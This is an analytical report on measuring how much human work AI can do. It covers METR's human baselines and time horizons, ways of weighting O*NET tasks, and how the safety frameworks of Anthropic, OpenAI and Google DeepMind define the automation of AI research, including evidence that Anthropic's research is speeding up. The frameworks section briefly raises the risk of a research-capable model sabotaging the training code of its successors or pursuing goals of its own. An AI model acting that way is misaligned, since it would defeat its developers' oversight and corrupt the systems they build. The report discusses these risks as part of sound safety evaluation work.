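When AI is compared with people's finished work, the standard it has to meet already reflects human failures. If graders compared two equally good experts on GDPval, each would match or beat the other about half the time, or slightly more often if some comparisons ended in ties. Parity is therefore a little above 50%, not 100%. A second freelancer given a brief from the Remote Labor Index would also sometimes produce worse work than the first one did. Testing this on even a few dozen briefs would show how far below 100% a human replacement would score.

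METR's contractors succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer original tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the people as to the AIs and got a human 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme. Taken literally, it would mean that AI had overtaken skilled professionals by early 2025, since OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of 110 minutes.

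*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an independent reanalysis, uses these human success rates to define a different horizon, the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The idea is sensible, but when the two curves have similar slopes, small changes in either curve can move the crossing point enormously. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of five hours and its log odds of success fall by 0.45 with each doubling of task length, while people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and their log odds fall by 0.40. The curves cross at about 76,000 hours. If the human log odds fall by 0.35 instead, people's success rate on eight-hour tasks rises only from 28% to 30%, but the crossing point drops to about 340 hours. One discussion of the measure is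 titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. Because people's success rates depend so much on how they were paid, the measure is a poor basis for forecasts.

Human results would also help to interpret tests of judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This failure is more serious if the staff find most of each other's designs useful than if they reject nine out of ten. METR did have human results for another task, scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than the humans.

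### Whether the people should have AI too

In METR's original study, people could not use AI tools on most of the longer tasks, but they could on seven machine-learning research tasks. To pass one of these research tasks, an AI had to reach the average score of people who had worked on it for about eight hours. Their access to AI may have raised that pass mark.

People without AI are the better comparison for tracking progress, because their abilities stay roughly the same from year to year. But an employer considering replacing someone has to compare the AI with that person as they work now, including any help they get from AI. If a job takes a person eight hours without AI and two hours with it, an AI that does the whole job alone saves two hours of pay. The AI also has to match the quality of what a person and an AI produce together, which will usually lower the share of work it is counted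 as able to do.

If the people AI is compared with use current AI tools, the measured length of a task falls as those tools improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours. If METR measured task length by timing people with AI assistants, switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would cut the length of this task by 45%, and an AI that could do it alone would get credit for a shorter task. The pilot covered only one task, of a kind that suits these models well, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

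Finding people to work without AI is also getting harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR experiment that compared how long developers took to work with and without AI. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understated how much AI speeds people up. The remaining volunteers' times may not represent the profession either. Comparing two AI models, as in the pilot, avoids this problem because everyone gets an AI, but it doesn't measure how long people take without one.

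### What to report about the people

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that claims of "super-human" AI performance often rest on human baselines that are neither rigorous nor well documented. The workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), reports that they reviewed 113 baselines. They also turned their framework into a reporting checklist.

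Five kinds of information matter most for estimates of what AI can do. METR's original study discloses all of them:

| Information | METR's original study | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Contractors in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience | Project insiders can be many times faster |
| Sample size | 558 attempts at the longer tasks; 148 of 169 tasks have human results | With one attempt per task, times are often wrong by a factor of two or more |
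| Incentives | Bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others | People may rush or give up |
| Time limits | Pay for up to eight hours per task | Someone who runs out of time counts as a failure |
| Equal conditions | Same computing environment as the AI; AI tools allowed on some tasks only | Different tools change both times and scores |

Averaging more attempts per task makes estimates of how long it takes much more accurate. If 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of the true time, 80% of four-attempt averages are within a factor of about 1.7. Pay affects recruitment as well as effort. Becker and colleagues cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50 and believe this changed who took part.

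*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, has similar requirements. Developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports by three AI developers from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few didn't appear in any report.

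METR's openness made the November reanalysis possible. To check whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, outsiders would also need to know which attempts came from the same person. An anonymous ID for each person would be enough, as long as people of different ability attempted some of the same tasks.

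## Adding task results up into one share

Language models could save massage therapists a lot of time on 44% of their tasks, if each supplemental task counts as half a core task. These tasks include planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. But they take up only 16% of a therapist's working time, according to *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). For actuaries, the share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of working time, because a few long analytical tasks fill most of their day.

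The AI is the same in both figures for each occupation, and only the weights in the share formula differ. The choice of denominator can affect the share just as much.

### Four kinds of weight

| Weight | What the share describes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lines on a task list | Depends on how someone divided the list |
| Hours | Working time | O\*NET doesn't record hours per task |
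| Wages | Labour costs | Assumes a worker's tasks are all worth the same per hour |
| Rated importance | Nothing with a unit | Hard to interpret |

For a whole economy, hour weights need information about occupations as well as tasks. The weight of task $i$ in occupation $o$ is

$$w_{io} = N_o \, H_o \, s_{io}$$

where $N_o$ is the number of workers, $H_o$ is the hours each of them works in a year, and $s_{io}$ is the share of those hours that goes to the task. Multiplying by hourly pay turns this into a wage weight. With equal weights, an occupation with 40 task statements counts twice as much as one with 20, even if it employs a hundredth as many people.

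Importance ratings are easy to use because O\*NET publishes them, but its questionnaire doesn't define "importance." Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that barbers rate both cleaning instruments and cutting hair as highly important, though they surely spend far more time cutting hair. The five-point scale also limits how much the weights can differ. If an occupation's ratings run from 3 to 5, the top task counts only 1.7 times as much as the bottom one, so weighting by importance will usually give a result close to counting every task equally.

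A task's importance can still be a better guide than the time spent on it to whether an AI could replace someone. Pilots spend very little time on emergencies, but an airline needs pilots who can handle them.

The choice of weights can also change the denominator, because some tasks have no importance rating and a researcher who weights by importance has to drop them. For this reason, *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which matches published instructions for AI agents to O\*NET's tasks, keeps only 17,951 of 18,797 task statements and loses 26 occupations entirely.

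### Hours from frequency answers

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimated how workers divide their time among 12,495 tasks. They started from the frequency answers in O\*NET's questionnaire and proceeded in three steps:

1. Convert each answer into a number of times per year. "Yearly or less" becomes 1, "daily" becomes 260, and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080, once for every hour of a full-time working year. Workers who don't do the task count as 0.
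2. Average these numbers over the workers in the occupation.
3. Divide each task's average by the total for all the occupation's tasks.

The result is a share of working time only if doing any task in an occupation once takes as long as doing any other task once. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that this assumption may give too little weight to long tasks that people rarely do.

The error from weighting tasks by frequency instead of hours can be large. A lawyer might supervise an assistant 260 times a year, for ten minutes each time, and write 24 briefs a year that take two eight-hour days each. Supervision would make up 92% of these two tasks by frequency but 10% by hours.

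To test the assumption, Bouquet and Sheffi recalculated the shares with all non-routine tasks taking longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They consider it unlikely that durations differ by more than tenfold, whereas their frequency weights differ by a factor of up to 2,080.

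A tenfold range in task duration looks too narrow. In the MIT survey by Mertens and colleagues, the reported time per task instance ranges from half an hour at the tenth percentile to 25 hours at the ninetieth. Some of that fiftyfold range comes from differences between occupations, but even within one occupation, a lawyer's ten-minute talk and two-day brief differ by a factor of 96. The robustness test gives all non-routine tasks the same duration, so it would not capture this difference either if both tasks counted as non-routine.

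### Adding the length of each task

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to fill this gap by estimating how long a task takes each time. When they asked a language model for durations directly, the totals came to more hours than people work. So they asked GPT-5.2 an easier question, which of two tasks takes longer, for every pair of tasks in an occupation. They combined the answers into a ranking and had a computer find durations $d_i$ that fit the ranking and fill a seven-hour day:

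$$\sum_i f_i \, d_i = 7 \text{ hours}$$

Here $f_i$ is how many times a day the average worker does task $i$, based on O\*NET's frequencies. The eighth hour is for breaks and work that O\*NET doesn't list. Several sets of durations can satisfy these conditions, and the researchers chose the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest tasks.

A ranking shows which task takes longer but not by how much. The method adds some of that information by requiring a minimum gap between neighbouring tasks in the ranking. In 64% of occupations, no set of durations could meet every requirement, so the researchers dropped some requirements, starting with those for the shortest tasks. The estimated hours therefore depend partly on the gap the researchers chose.

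They checked the ranking with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. It agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's did (correlations of 0.50 to 0.66, compared with 0.46 to 0.67 for individual workers). This is good evidence for the order of the tasks, but it doesn't show whether an actuary spends 89% of the day on exposed work. Neither research team compared its time shares with records of how people spend their hours.

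The two methods can disagree badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that ranking tasks by frequency alone correlated significantly with ranking them by their own estimated time shares in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the correlation was negative on average. The tasks people do most often are frequently quick, so the frequency method is a poor choice for jobs that mix short and long tasks, as most office jobs do. The newer time-share estimates are more believable for those jobs, but an economy-wide figure that changes a lot between the two methods deserves little confidence.

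Time weights also change which occupations seem most exposed. Of the top 25 under the older core and supplemental weights, 11 are no longer in the top 25 under time weights. Nine of the 11 are clerical or customer service occupations, such as bookkeeping clerks and telemarketers. The 11 that replace them include economists, statisticians and judicial law clerks. The exposed share falls for most occupations but rises for the most exposed ones.

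#### From hours to wages

Weighting tasks by wages gives well-paid work more influence on the total. Bouquet and Sheffi combined their time shares with pay data and the 2023 exposure ratings. Tasks that a language model could speed up only with additional software account for 42.0% of labour input but 51.2% of pay. Including the tasks a chatbot could speed up by itself raises the totals to 57.0% of labour input and 66.3% of pay.

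This method divides each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to the time spent on them, so within a single occupation, hour weights and wage weights give the same share. A law partner's hour of filing counts for as much money as an hour in court, although the firm could have paid an assistant much less to do the filing. If AI mostly takes over the simpler parts of well-paid jobs, wage weights overstate the value of the work it does.

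### What is in the denominator

In the results of Mertens and colleagues, repair work came out above legal work, with success rates of 69.0% and 49.8%.

GPT-4's screen for time savings had removed most repair tasks but few legal ones, so these results do not mean that AI can do more of a mechanic's job than of a lawyer's. In the last column below, every removed task counts as a failure.

| Group | Tasks kept by the screen | Success on tested tasks | Success if removed tasks count as failures |
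|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 69.0% | 20% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 55.6% | 52% |

The ranking reverses when the tasks the screen removed are counted as ones AI can't do. The repair tasks that remain presumably involve a lot of writing or planning, and AI does well on them, but they are a small part of the occupation's list. Across all groups, the screen kept 62.6% of tasks, so the survey's overall success rate of 60% becomes about 38% of all tasks.

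The last column is a rough calculation. It gives every task equal weight, assumes that the tested tasks are typical of those that passed the screen, and assumes that AI fails at every task GPT-4 screened out. Mertens and colleagues state that their results do not describe all human work. Their own denominator is more useful for comparing AI models on written work, because adding thousands of physical tasks that every language model fails would shrink the differences between models.

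Using an AI model to screen tasks also makes success rates harder to compare over time. A newer model might predict savings on harder tasks, so those tasks would be included in the test. The success rate could then fall even though AI had improved.

#### Work without a test

An occupation can also be in the denominator even if no one has tested AI on much of its work. The benchmarks in Mercor's map cover only 4.9% of O\*NET's tasks and about 10% of working hours, as estimated from the time shares of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, but 208 of 923 occupations (23%) have at least one covered task.

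The share of hours is about twice the share of tasks partly because benchmark makers have focused on occupations with large total pay. For example, benchmarks include many prompts for lawyers' tasks but hardly any for the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could plausibly help with those just as much.

Low coverage leaves a very wide range of possible answers. If tests cover a fraction $c$ of all hours, and an AI can do a fraction $q$ of the hours tested, its share of all hours lies between

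$$c\,q \quad \text{and} \quad c\,q + (1-c)$$

If benchmarks cover 10% of working hours and AI succeeds on half of those, the share of work AI can do could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on how much of the untested work it can do. Knowledge from outside the benchmarks, such as the fact that a language model can't lay bricks, narrows this range.

Mercor has a commercial interest in this finding. It connects experts with AI developers and runs the APEX benchmarks, which are among the 29, so it benefits if developers conclude that they need more tests. Mercor also acknowledges that its limit on the number of benchmarks per group of occupations lowers measured coverage in software engineering.

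Academic researchers had found similar gaps, however. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents to O\*NET and found that computer and mathematical work dominated. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the paper classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. This is useful support but not fully independent, because Mercor adapted its matching method from the paper.

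As with GDPval, coverage depends on how finely work is divided. Together, the 43 benchmarks touch 85.4% of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities, far more than Mercor's 4.9% of task statements.

### One invented occupation, several shares

The following occupation and all its numbers are invented. The occupation has five tasks. An AI has attempted the three that involve only documents and cannot do the other two.

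| Task | Share of hours | Success at minimal quality | Success at average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Research | 20% | 80% | 55% |
| Record review | 15% | 70% | 40% |
| Client meetings | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervision | 10% | 0% | 0% |

"Minimal" and "average" quality are pass marks like those in the MIT survey. With the minimal pass mark and a required success rate of 50%, the AI gets credit for drafting, research and record review. These are three of five tasks (60%), 65% of hours (30 + 20 + 15), and all of the testable tasks. Other combinations give these results:

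| Pass mark and rule for credit | All tasks | All hours | Testable tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal quality, at least 50% of the time | 60% | 65% | 100% |
| Average quality, at least 50% of the time | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| Minimal quality, at least 90% of the time | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Average quality, at least 90% of the time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal quality, credit equal to success rate | 48% | 53.5% | 80% |
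| Average quality, credit equal to success rate | 31% | 35% | 52% |

The 53.5%, for example, is the sum of each task's hours multiplied by its success rate:

$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.70 = 0.535$$

Weighting by wages would give the same results as weighting by hours, because there is only one occupation. Weighting by importance would change the equal-count share only slightly. If workers rated the importance of the five tasks 4.2, 4.0, 3.4, 4.6 and 3.8, in the order of the first table, the share would fall from 60% to 58%.

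If the starting share is 65% of hours, the two choices with the largest effect are raising the required success rate to 90%, which lowers the share by 35 percentage points, and leaving out the two tasks AI cannot do, which raises it by 35. Requiring average instead of minimal quality lowers the share by 15 points, and counting tasks instead of hours lowers it by five. If the starting point is average quality, the required success rate matters most. Raising it to 90% lowers the share of hours from 50% to zero, while leaving out those two tasks raises it only to 77%.

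The required success rate changes the share this much because most of the AI's success rates fall between 50% and 90%. If the AI succeeded 95% of the time on all three document tasks, both requirements would give the same share. The pass mark wouldn't change the share either, as long as the AI did equally well at average quality.

The choice of denominator matters more when the test leaves out more of the job. Here it leaves out 35% of the hours. For a programmer it might leave out very little, but for a mechanic it could leave out nearly everything, and then the choice of denominator would matter more than all the other choices.

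Weights hardly matter in this example because the three document tasks take about as long as the average task. If client meetings took 70% of the hours and the document tasks together took only 20%, the AI could still do 60% of the tasks, but they would take up only 20% of the hours. Replacing the older weights with time changes the exposed share of an actuary's work by 52 points, which is more than any single change to the 65% in the example.

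The effect of each choice also depends on the others. Moving from minimal to average quality lowers the share by 15 points under the 50% requirement and by 30 under the 90% requirement. To show which choice matters for a particular estimate, researchers should publish the results for every reasonable combination, as in the second table. This takes only a few minutes once the task results exist.

### What a published estimate must state

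1. **The list of work:** which version of which list, and how finely it divides the work.
2. **The evidence:** whether anyone tested an AI on the tasks, and if so, which AI, with which tools, and when.
3. **The pass mark:** how good a piece of work must be, and who judges it.
4. **The rule for credit:** the required success rate or an average, and the number of attempts per task.
5. **The human baseline:** whose work or working times the AI is up against, and under what conditions.
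6. **The weights:** where they come from, and how the result changes with a different set.
7. **The denominator:** which tasks the researcher removed, why, and how the share treats tasks that nobody tested.

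## How safety frameworks define the automation of AI research

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that state which model abilities would worry them and what they will do once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers a response. Companies set these thresholds in advance because a company that has just finished an expensive model has an incentive to judge it safe enough.

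Most thresholds concern what users could do with a model, such as build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The thresholds for AI research exist for other reasons. A model that can do this research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, possibly before anyone has built safeguards. Someone who stole the model could use it to do their own AI research. And a model that writes the training code for its successors would have many chances to sabotage them, if it had a reason to.

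This threshold also most resembles a claim about the share of work AI can do, because AI research is a paid occupation with tasks, working hours and employees to compare the model with. A company testing whether a model can do AI research must therefore choose a unit of work, a pass mark and a human baseline, just as an economist measuring that share must. An evaluator testing for help with a biological weapon instead checks whether the model makes one harmful project much easier for someone with limited training.

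### Six thresholds at three companies

The table gives the wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of March 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. All three companies revise their frameworks often, so the wording may differ in other versions.

| Threshold | Unit | Pass mark | Human baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
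| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | A role | Full automation | An entry-level researcher who works remotely | Stronger security, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Speed of progress | Two years of progress in one | Average pace from 2018 to 2024 | Still stronger security |
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | As much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would give | The same researchers in 2024 | Security controls |
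| OpenAI, Critical | A role or speed of progress | A superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, kept up for several months | Human scientists, or the pace in 2024 | No further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed of progress | "Substantially" faster | Historical pace | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
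| Google DeepMind, automation | A team | Full automation at comparable cost | Any Google team that works on improving AI | The same, with stricter security |

"Full automation" means that the AI can do 100% of what the person or team does, so an AI that can do 95% of an entry-level researcher's tasks falls short. Entry-level researchers also fail at some of their tasks, but none of the six definitions, including Anthropic's, includes a required success rate for the AI.

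A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps a researcher as much as a good assistant would, compared with the same researcher in 2024. It doesn't have to do anyone's whole job. Because the baseline is fixed at 2024, it excludes newer AI tools, and the threshold doesn't rise as those tools improve.

Of the three, only Google DeepMind includes cost. An agent that did a team's work for ten times the team's budget would not meet its automation threshold. This condition could matter for a while, since Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that coding agents at OpenAI cost up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher. That is about 20 times the price of an eight-hour day at the rate METR used for software professionals. The agents could still cost less than hiring people if they do the work of 30.

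#### Changes between versions

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a single threshold, which a model could cross either by fully automating the entry-level role or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The company measured progress by effective training compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It estimated that this grew about 35-fold a year on average, so two years' growth in one year would be roughly a thousandfold increase. The March 2025 version split the two conditions into separate thresholds.

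In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote them again. Version 3.0 covers AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as AI, energy and weapons development. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to unilaterally hold back any model whose required safeguards weren't ready. It now publishes risk reports in which it makes its case for how large the remaining risk is.

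OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated AI research as part of "model autonomy." Its example of a critical ability was an AI that finds and confirms, on its own, a way to halve the computing power needed for training. OpenAI could have tested for this directly because it is a single task with a clear result. The 2025 version instead refers to a role the AI could fill and a speed of research progress, which are closer to what the company fears but much harder to test.

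Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. The February 2025 version changed the example to a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, and the September 2025 version dropped the number. The February version covered a model that "can" speed up AI development or has done so, but the September version covers only a model that has done so. A model can therefore reach the September threshold only after progress has sped up.

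Safety frameworks have generally moved from defining automation by the roles AI can fill towards defining it by how much AI speeds up research. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives one good reason for this change. He or she calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because AI changes which work a company does. For example, researchers who used to run ten experiments a month might now have agents run 200 quick ones. AI would then do most of the work by any count, but nobody would have run most of those experiments by hand, and they may add little.

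#### The law

Legislators have mostly left the definition to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework with their own thresholds, follow it, and cover risks from models they use internally. The act sets no threshold for automated research, so a company that writes "substantially" instead of "twofold" in its framework also gives itself more room under the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research among the things developers should consider when identifying serious risks, but it sets no threshold either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats what counts as AI-driven self-improvement as a question still open for regulators.

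### The tasks OpenAI gives its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, contains the most detailed figures so far on how AI does a developer's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates by how long the work would take a person:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
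|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's employees gave the agents these tasks, so they include the vague requests and awkward files that benchmark makers tend to remove. An agent passes if it completes the task without human intervention. Both the human working times and the success rates are estimates. The success rates can be too low if researchers step in out of impatience when the agent would have finished alone, or too high if they accept results that later turn out to be faulty.

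The denominator includes only the work that researchers chose to hand over, not all research. Researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, so 46% probably overstates how much of all two-to-four-hour research work the agents could do. The rise since March could understate the agents' improvement if researchers now trust them with harder tasks, or overstate it if researchers have learned to delegate the kinds of work that agents do well. For example, if the only tasks were monitoring and serving code, in equal numbers, October's success rates would average 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the average would be 65.5% with the same agents.

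These percentages don't measure how close OpenAI is to its High threshold, because an assistant's value depends on how much work it completes as well as how often it succeeds. If a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks a week and they finish 46% of them, they save about 14 hours of human work. At the same success rate, 30 such tasks would save about 41 hours, roughly a full week for a research engineer. Comparing either figure with the threshold would also require subtracting the time the researcher spends writing requests and dealing with failures, and knowing how often a mid-career engineer would have succeeded.

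Other parts of OpenAI's report come closer to the framework's wording. They cover how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run, how much code changes, and how OpenAI's models score on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index could help show whether a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Udinmwen quotes OpenAI's summary that "humans are still central to AI development."

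The two time bands allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. Fitting a curve like METR's, with each band represented by its midpoint on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives the agents a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% figures are extrapolated far outside the measured bands, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts imply. The agents seem to have become much better at longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, perhaps because some short requests fail for reasons largely unrelated to the agent.

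### Anthropic: from a staff survey to a measured speed

Anthropic's evidence has changed along with its thresholds. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence from tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how employees used the model.

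METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but not its argument. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a poor framing, and because people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." More importantly for the threshold, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

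In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

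Around the same time, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analyzed Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree, and that's a big assumption, since AI models can write long-winded code. Even if researchers' output did double, the pace of AI progress wouldn't necessarily double, because experiments also need computing power.

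#### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

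METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. The published basis for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
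| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the unreleased models raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. This matters for forecasts because a single jump would not imply faster progress afterward.

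In reporting the result, AP (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the qualifier "on well-specified tasks." The qualifier matters because a benchmark index can't show whether models have improved as fast at work without clear answers. An index also has no natural unit, so twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents the same improvement across the scale.

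METR judged, more tentatively, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably played a larger part in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, suggests that one such cause may be a one-time benefit from training models to reason at length, which Anthropic would have had a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this training, and nobody credited coding agents, which were then too weak. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

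This is a strong objection to reading the index alone as proof that AI is speeding up AI research. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

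#### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had apparently been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold.

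The answer depends partly on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. Anthropic's 2025 wording referred to a model's ability to cause the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone brings it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the confidence interval (1.5) and 2.4 at the upper end (2.8). The total is therefore close to a doubling and the part due to AI is probably below it, but the evidence allows either figure to be above or below a doubling.

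The baselines also differ. In 2024 Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration by the effective compute of the world's most capable model, compared with 2018–2024. METR used an index of abilities to compare Anthropic's own models with those from March 2024 to October 2025. METR could hardly have used 2018–2024, since Anthropic was founded in 2021. If progress in METR's baseline period was a quarter faster than in 2018–2024, a pace of 1.9 times the later rate would be about 2.4 times the earlier one. If progress was slower than in 2018–2024, the same pace would be less than 1.9 times the earlier rate, and so further from the threshold.

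Because a doubling can be read in so many ways, it is more useful as a warning than as a strict threshold. When the central estimate is 1.9 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the risk is about the same whether a company reports "not yet" or "roughly two", and the safeguards should be ready in either case.

### Research that software can't score

METR's November 20 update (Kinniment et al.) covers some work that a capabilities index leaves out. This includes the two tests of judgement on which models fell short, which were designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

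Models are getting better at designing evaluations, according to Newsroom America. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar," and it now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar." The bar must be set below usefulness, since METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read every design, they may disagree about what makes one good, and a doubling time can't be calculated from ratings on a scale of a few phrases.

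Progress may be slower here partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each success, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on them.

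How much this weakness matters depends on the threshold. An entry-level researcher can often rely on someone else to choose the question, so a model that designs poor evaluations might still automate most of that role. It couldn't fully automate "any team" at Google that works on improving AI, because some of those teams have to decide what to study, and it couldn't be a superhuman research scientist. These decisions may take a team only a few hours a month, so they would barely affect a share weighted by working time.

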